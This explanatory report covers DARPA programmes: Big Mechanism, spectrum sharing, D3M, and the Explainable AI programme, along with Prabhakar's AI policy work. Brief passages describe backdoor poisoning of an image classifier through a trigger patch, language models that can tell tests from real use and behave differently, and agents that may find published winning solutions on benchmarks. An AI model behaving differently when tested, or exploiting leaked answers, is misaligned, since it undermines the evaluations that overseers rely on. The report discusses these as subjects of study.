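Several teams told MITRE that they had not designed their systems for the biologists who might use them, but parts of the systems found users anyway. *From prior knowledge to data-informed models*, a recent review of methods for modeling cells, still lists Reach, which extracts interactions from papers, and INDRA, which combines the output of several such programs, among the main text-mining tools.

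### Radios that share

Regulators usually give each radio user a fixed band of frequencies, which is wasted whenever that user isn't transmitting. The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which began in 2016, tested whether radios could coordinate with one another to share frequencies. DARPA held the final in October 2019, almost three years after Prabhakar left.

The teams competed on Colosseum, a test bed of 128 two-antenna radios. US Ignite describes it as an emulator of radio channels, and DARPA could use it to reproduce the same conditions for every team. In each match, three to five teams' networks shared the same spectrum, according to Space Daily's *DARPA awards 6 teams during final Spectrum Collaboration Challenge Qualifier*. Each network was meant to complete as many data transfers as possible while cooperating with its rivals.

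Ten teams reached the final. After each of five rounds, the two lowest scorers played each other and the loser was eliminated. The remaining five then competed in a round that included older radios, which are sensitive to interference. DARPA (2019) reported that GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won $2 million after beating a team of current and former Vanderbilt researchers by one point. GatorWings had finished fifth and sixth in the two preliminary contests.

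The winning radio used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from trial and reward, to make the best use of any free spectrum, but DARPA described the system as only one step beyond basic rules. *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (SC2) Dataset* (2020) notes that teams used hand-tuned expert systems as well as machine learning. The contest is therefore better evidence that radios can share spectrum automatically than that machine learning is the way to do it.

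DARPA said the radios outperformed fixed allocation and acknowledged that the technology was at an early stage, but its announcement of the final gives no figure for the improvement. Colosseum, the test bed, moved to Northeastern University, where researchers outside the contest could use it.

### Automating the data scientist

D3M aimed to let experts in other subjects build statistical models without a data scientist. DARPA (2016) announced it on 17 June 2016 with an example from New York University. Researchers there had modeled traffic on every block of downtown Manhattan to simulate the effects of ride-sharing. The modeling took about 30 person-months, and exploring and cleaning the city's data took more than 60.

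Shen, who also ran Memex, wanted machines to learn from past examples how to build new models. *An Overview of the DARPA Data Driven Discovery of Models (D3M) Program* (Lippmann, Campbell and Campbell, 2016) describes a second goal, making data scientists more productive.

A D3M system builds its model as a pipeline of ready-made parts. One part might fill gaps in a table, the next might convert dates into numbers, and the last makes the prediction. The system tries a pipeline, scores it on data held back from training, and uses the score to choose the next one, repeating until time runs out. *AlphaD3M*, by Lopez, Lourenço and colleagues, counts 22 parts for cleaning a table, 87 for transforming it and 44 for sorting its rows into classes, which makes 84,216 combinations before anyone adjusts a setting. Because a system can't try them all, the one the paper describes narrows the search by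 checking which parts worked on similar data.

In summer 2019 DARPA tested ten of the systems on 95 tasks they had not seen, with three hours for each, and compared the results with models from two expert teams. *The Machine Learning Bazaar* (2019), by members of the MIT team that came second, reports that the best system beat one expert team on 57 tasks (60 percent) but the other on only 31 (33 percent).

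D3M also did not need to beat experts to be useful, because a biologist without a data scientist would gain from a model somewhat worse than an expert's. The 2019 test did not compare what the biologist can do with and without the software, which would be more useful to know.

According to Carnegie Mellon University, software by its own Saswati Ray led D3M's evaluations for two years, even though the other teams received her code after each one. The program also produced 312 reusable parts and a public database of about 2.5 million pipelines. But companies had trouble adopting automated machine learning in general. *Fits and Starts* (2021) found that the available tools did not yet cover the whole job, from preparing data to communicating results, and that people already skilled in data science still benefited from them. These findings fit D3M's second goal better than its first.

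### Do general-purpose models now do this work?

D3M aimed to automate the building of machine-learning models, a goal that has since largely been met. The closest current test is MLE-bench, which uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a data set. A language model working as an agent reads the task, writes and runs its own code, and earns a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entries. The best system's medal rate rose from 17 percent in late 2024 to over 60 percent in early 2026, according to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026).

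In *Praxist*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) report that the programming assistant Claude Code, running on the model Claude Opus 4.8, won medals in 55 of the 75 contests at a cost of $38,370, or about $510 a contest. Their own company's system, which passes lessons from one round of experiments to the next, won 60 medals for $3,054. These agents can write whatever a task requires, whereas D3M's systems could only combine parts already supplied to them.

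The medal counts may overstate the agents' ability. The contests are public, so an agent that searches the web or draws on a library of past solutions may find the winning entry to the contest it is attempting. Jin and colleagues note that such concerns contributed to a pause in new submissions to the MLE-bench leaderboard. In their own experiment, they excluded any material that the test contest could have influenced. Lessons from the best human solutions to 148 other contests more than doubled an agent's average score on 12 tasks, so the agent still had much to learn from human experts.

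Kaggle also supplies the data, the question and the measure of success. In the New York example, preparing the data took twice as long as building the model. Agents that write code can also help prepare data, but a medal on MLE-bench is little evidence of how well they do it.

The evidence for Big Mechanism is weaker and older. In *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and Saucerman (2025) asked general-purpose models to construct three signaling networks that experts had built by hand. The models recovered 24 to 58 percent of the reactions, and their networks predicted the effects of disturbing a cell with 5 to 26 percent accuracy. The experts' networks had reached 77 to 95 percent, according to a later version of the study, *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*. *PubMedCausal* (2026) reports that language models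 often mistake statistical association for cause when they extract findings from biomedical papers.

However, models have improved a great deal since July 2025, and building a network on request is a different task from reading 1,000 papers and citing the evidence for each link. Researchers already use language models alongside the older tools to read papers. *VIOLIN*, a system for comparing and merging networks, takes interactions extracted by GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 as well as by Reach and INDRA.

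No one seems to have published a repeat of MITRE's drug test with a current model. A high score would be hard to interpret, because the melanoma results have been public for years and a model may have seen them in training. MITRE recommended testing the systems' hypotheses in the laboratory, which would also be a fairer test of a language model.

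## Can AI systems explain themselves well enough to be trusted?

Big Mechanism's software backed its causal models with quotations that a biologist could look up, but most machine-learning systems give only an answer. DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) set out to build systems that also give reasons, so that users could tell when to rely on them.

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) dates the formulation of XAI to 2015. Program manager David Gunning presented it to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016. Prabhakar oversaw the planning but left DARPA before the research began, which ran from May 2017 to 2021.

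Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, told bidders that users should be able to say why a system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its mistakes. He expected each team to cost $800,000 to $2 million a year. At those rates, the 11 teams DARPA funded to build systems would have cost about $9 million to $22 million a year in total.

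### Three ways to get an explanation

XAI started from an apparent trade-off in which the most accurate methods, such as neural networks with many layers, were the hardest to understand. A decision tree, which a person can follow from one question to the next, was usually less accurate. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, illustrate this with a "notional" graph, meaning one that does not plot measurements. The trade-off is real for photographs, where no short list of rules comes close to a neural network's accuracy, but it is much weaker for tables of ordinary records, where simple models often do about as well.

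DARPA funded three strategies for making systems explainable without losing accuracy. The first, deep explanation, modifies a neural network so that people can understand what it has learned. Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons (the network's basic units) to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its system could then identify those parts as the reason for classifying something as a bicycle.

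Interpretable models are built with a structure that people can read. A Bayesian rule list, for example, is a series of if-then rules, each with a probability. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas used a family of models that includes decision trees to recognize what people were doing in cooking videos.

Model induction experiments on a system without changing it. LIME, a tool from 2016, makes many altered copies of an input, such as copies of a photograph with different parts hidden, and records how the system's answer changes. It then fits a simple model to the results to indicate which parts of the photograph mattered most.

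LIME works on almost any system, but its simple model is only an approximation and can misrepresent the system. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also criticizes tools such as LIME for blurring the distinction between correlation and causation. The criticism applies more to how people read the results than to the experiment, which does test what causes the system to give its answer. Suppose a hospital's model has learned that patients scanned on a portable machine are more likely to be seriously ill. LIME might correctly show that the model relies on a mark the machine leaves on each scan. A doctor who took the mark for a symptom would be misled, though the same result would reveal a serious flaw to an engineer testing the model.

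Explanation methods can improve accuracy. Guided Zoom, from the University of California, Berkeley, checks whether a network is using the same kind of visual evidence it relied on in training, and can correct the network's first answer. Matt Turek, who later managed XAI, reports in his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that the method raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on similar-looking birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. The gains are small, but they suggest that explanations need not reduce accuracy.

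### How DARPA defined and tested trust

An explanation's success depends on its effect on the user, which can't be judged by inspecting the software, so DARPA planned experiments with people. Five of the 11 teams worked on helping analysts sift through data, three on autonomous systems such as drones, and three on both. A separate team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

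Participants were to do a task under four conditions: using the new system with full, partial or no explanations, or using a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing full explanations with none isolates their effect, since the underlying system is the same. Partial explanations show which features of an explanation matter. Comparing the new system with the standard one shows whether a team gave up accuracy to make its system explainable.

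The evaluators planned to measure whether people liked the explanations, understood the system, did the task better and trusted the system appropriately. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, so a user who accepts every answer also scores 80. An explanation that only reassures the user doesn't change that score, however much the user likes it. If the explanation leads the user to reverse 12 wrong answers and 3 right ones, the score rises to 80 + 12 − 3 = 89.

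Making the user more skeptical is not enough. If a system gets 80 of 100 answers right, a user who reverses 15 at random will, on average, reverse 12 right answers and 3 wrong ones, lowering the score to 71. Reversing an answer helps only if that answer is more likely to be wrong than right, and wrong answers become harder to identify as systems improve. With a system that is right 98 percent of the time, the user has to find the one wrong answer in fifty.

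### What the experiments found

Turek counts about 12,700 participants in XAI's user studies, some 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example on Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough that people needed help, and the mental effort of interpreting them could hinder performance. Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is what appropriate trust requires. His slides give no effect sizes, and the participant total combines many different experiments, so it is a poor guide to the strength of any one result.

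Researchers at Oregon State University found that it was hard to choose a good explanation. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, describe a game in which an AI-controlled tank chose which of four areas to attack. The 124 participants tried to predict each of 14 decisions before watching it, then wrote down how they thought the AI worked. One group got no explanations, one saw maps of the parts of the screen that most influenced the AI, one saw bars showing the rewards it predicted, and one saw both the maps and the bars.

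People who saw both the maps and the bars wrote significantly better descriptions of the AI than people who saw neither. The bars helped more than the maps in predicting the AI's next move, but results varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no single explanation was best. There was no sign that any group improved with practice.

The Oregon State team then tried changing how people used the explanations. It adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. Participants watched AI players compete in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They wrote down what they thought should happen, then what did happen and why, and then what they would change. Predicting first kept them from passively accepting whatever the AI did.

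In a test where everyone saw the same explanations, people who followed this procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems with the AI's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for people who did not. They also found more of its ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports was correct.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by a team at Charles River Analytics, reports that many agents trained by trial and reward seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle (they failed when conditions changed) and hard to explain. If an agent has no general strategy, an explanation that describes one will mislead the user. The team also found that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often held on to them.

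Explanations were more clearly useful to people inspecting a system for flaws. An attacker who tampers with an image classifier's training data can make it give wrong answers whenever a trigger, such as a colored patch, appears in a picture. Turek reports that a person using a tool from Carnegie Mellon University detected such tampering better than the automated systems of September 2020. As in the after-action reviews, the person had time to study the system's behavior and was looking for faults. Most users deciding whether to accept an answer don't have that time and aren't looking for faults.

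### When every answer comes with a reason

XAI's researchers had to work hard to get explanations from neural networks. Today's language models will write a fluent explanation for almost any answer on request. But that explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such reasons help. They recruited 320 people online and gave each 20 cases to judge. Half the participants predicted whether a student would pass a course, and the others predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

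The explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong. People who saw only predictions were better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

Marusich and colleagues had not planned to compare right and wrong predictions, so the comparison needs repeating. Their participants were not experts in the subject, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but its explanations for the remaining mistakes might be more convincing.

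Other evidence is mixed. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which older kinds of explanation typically did not improve decisions, but also a mushroom-picking experiment in which they did. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes research in which causal explanations helped people notice that an AI was wrong. When the AI's answer was right but its explanation was flawed, most participants tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best form of support depends on the task, and recommends measuring both how confident people feel and how well they recover from the AI's errors.

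Showing users how uncertain a prediction is may be a simpler and more effective kind of help. In a 2024 experiment by some of the GPT-4o study's researchers, people made better decisions when they could see this uncertainty. This makes sense because a user with limited time mainly needs to know which answers to check, and an argument in favor of every answer does not help with that. However, a confidence figure helps only if it is accurate.

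Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network instead of having it generate an explanation, as Raytheon BBN did when it matched neurons to wheels and handlebars. But a faithful account of those workings may not be simple. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* gives the example of models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies. When given new problems, these models can fail to apply Newton's laws and instead use shortcuts that work only for a particular task. Knowing about such shortcuts could help an engineer see where the model is likely to fail, though it would not reassure a user.

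### Prabhakar at the White House

Prabhakar became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 she took a laptop into the Oval Office to show President Biden what the new AI could do, according to a WIRED profile by Steven Levy excerpted in the newsletter Ben's Bites.

Seven AI companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, including internal and external testing of their models before release. Eight more joined in September. *White House science adviser says new safeguards…* (2023), an Associated Press interview from August in Fortune, describes Prabhakar as helping to guide the government's approach. She said that market pressure limited how far companies could go, even with good intentions, and that the government also had to act. Her influence is hard to separate from that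 of the other officials involved, and she publicly credited Biden with securing the commitments.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Prabhakar had told Congress in September that the administration was preparing it, but that does not establish which parts were hers. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which she had led in the 1990s, to develop guidelines for testing. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within the standards institute, continued and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

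By then Prabhakar had publicly played down the need for explanations. The Associated Press asked her how realistic it was to make AI models explainable, which Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had called a priority. She replied that deep-learning systems were "black box in nature", but that most of the risks people face come from things they cannot explain. Her example was a medicine she took every day, although she could not predict exactly how it would interact with her cells. Clinical trials had made medicines safe enough to use, and she thought imperfect measures of safety and effectiveness could do the same for AI.

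Her comparison shows why an explanation isn't always necessary, but AI is harder to test than a drug. A clinical trial tests a particular treatment for a particular condition, whereas people use the same language model for thousands of purposes, and its developer may replace it within months. Unlike a drug, some language models can also distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently.

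The emphasis had changed since 2016, when Gunning called explainable AI "essential" in his slides if users were to trust AI systems appropriately. By the time of the interview, Prabhakar clearly thought people could trust a system that nobody fully understood, though one answer to a reporter does not prove that she had given up on explanation.

The risks she had to deal with had also changed. In *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (2023), she told a House subcommittee that many of the dangers to safety and security still came from AI's limitations and mistakes, including vehicle crashes and battlefield errors. But she added that better AI could make it easier to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A model's ability to explain itself well doesn't protect anyone from a user who wants to build a weapon, but testing can at least show whether the model will provide dangerous help.

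People still have reasons other than trust to want explanations. Someone refused a loan needs to know why in order to correct a mistake or challenge the decision, and evidence that the system is accurate on average does not help with that. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Prabhakar cited in her testimony, includes a right to notice and explanation. OSTP published it the month she arrived, so her predecessors had done most of the work.

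Some of the government uses she described to Congress avoid part of the problem. The Social Security Administration uses AI to find medical evidence for the officials who decide disability claims, and patent examiners use it to find earlier documents. An official can read and judge what the software finds without knowing why it was selected. But if the software misses a crucial medical record, the official may never know, and only testing on files with known contents would show how often that happens.
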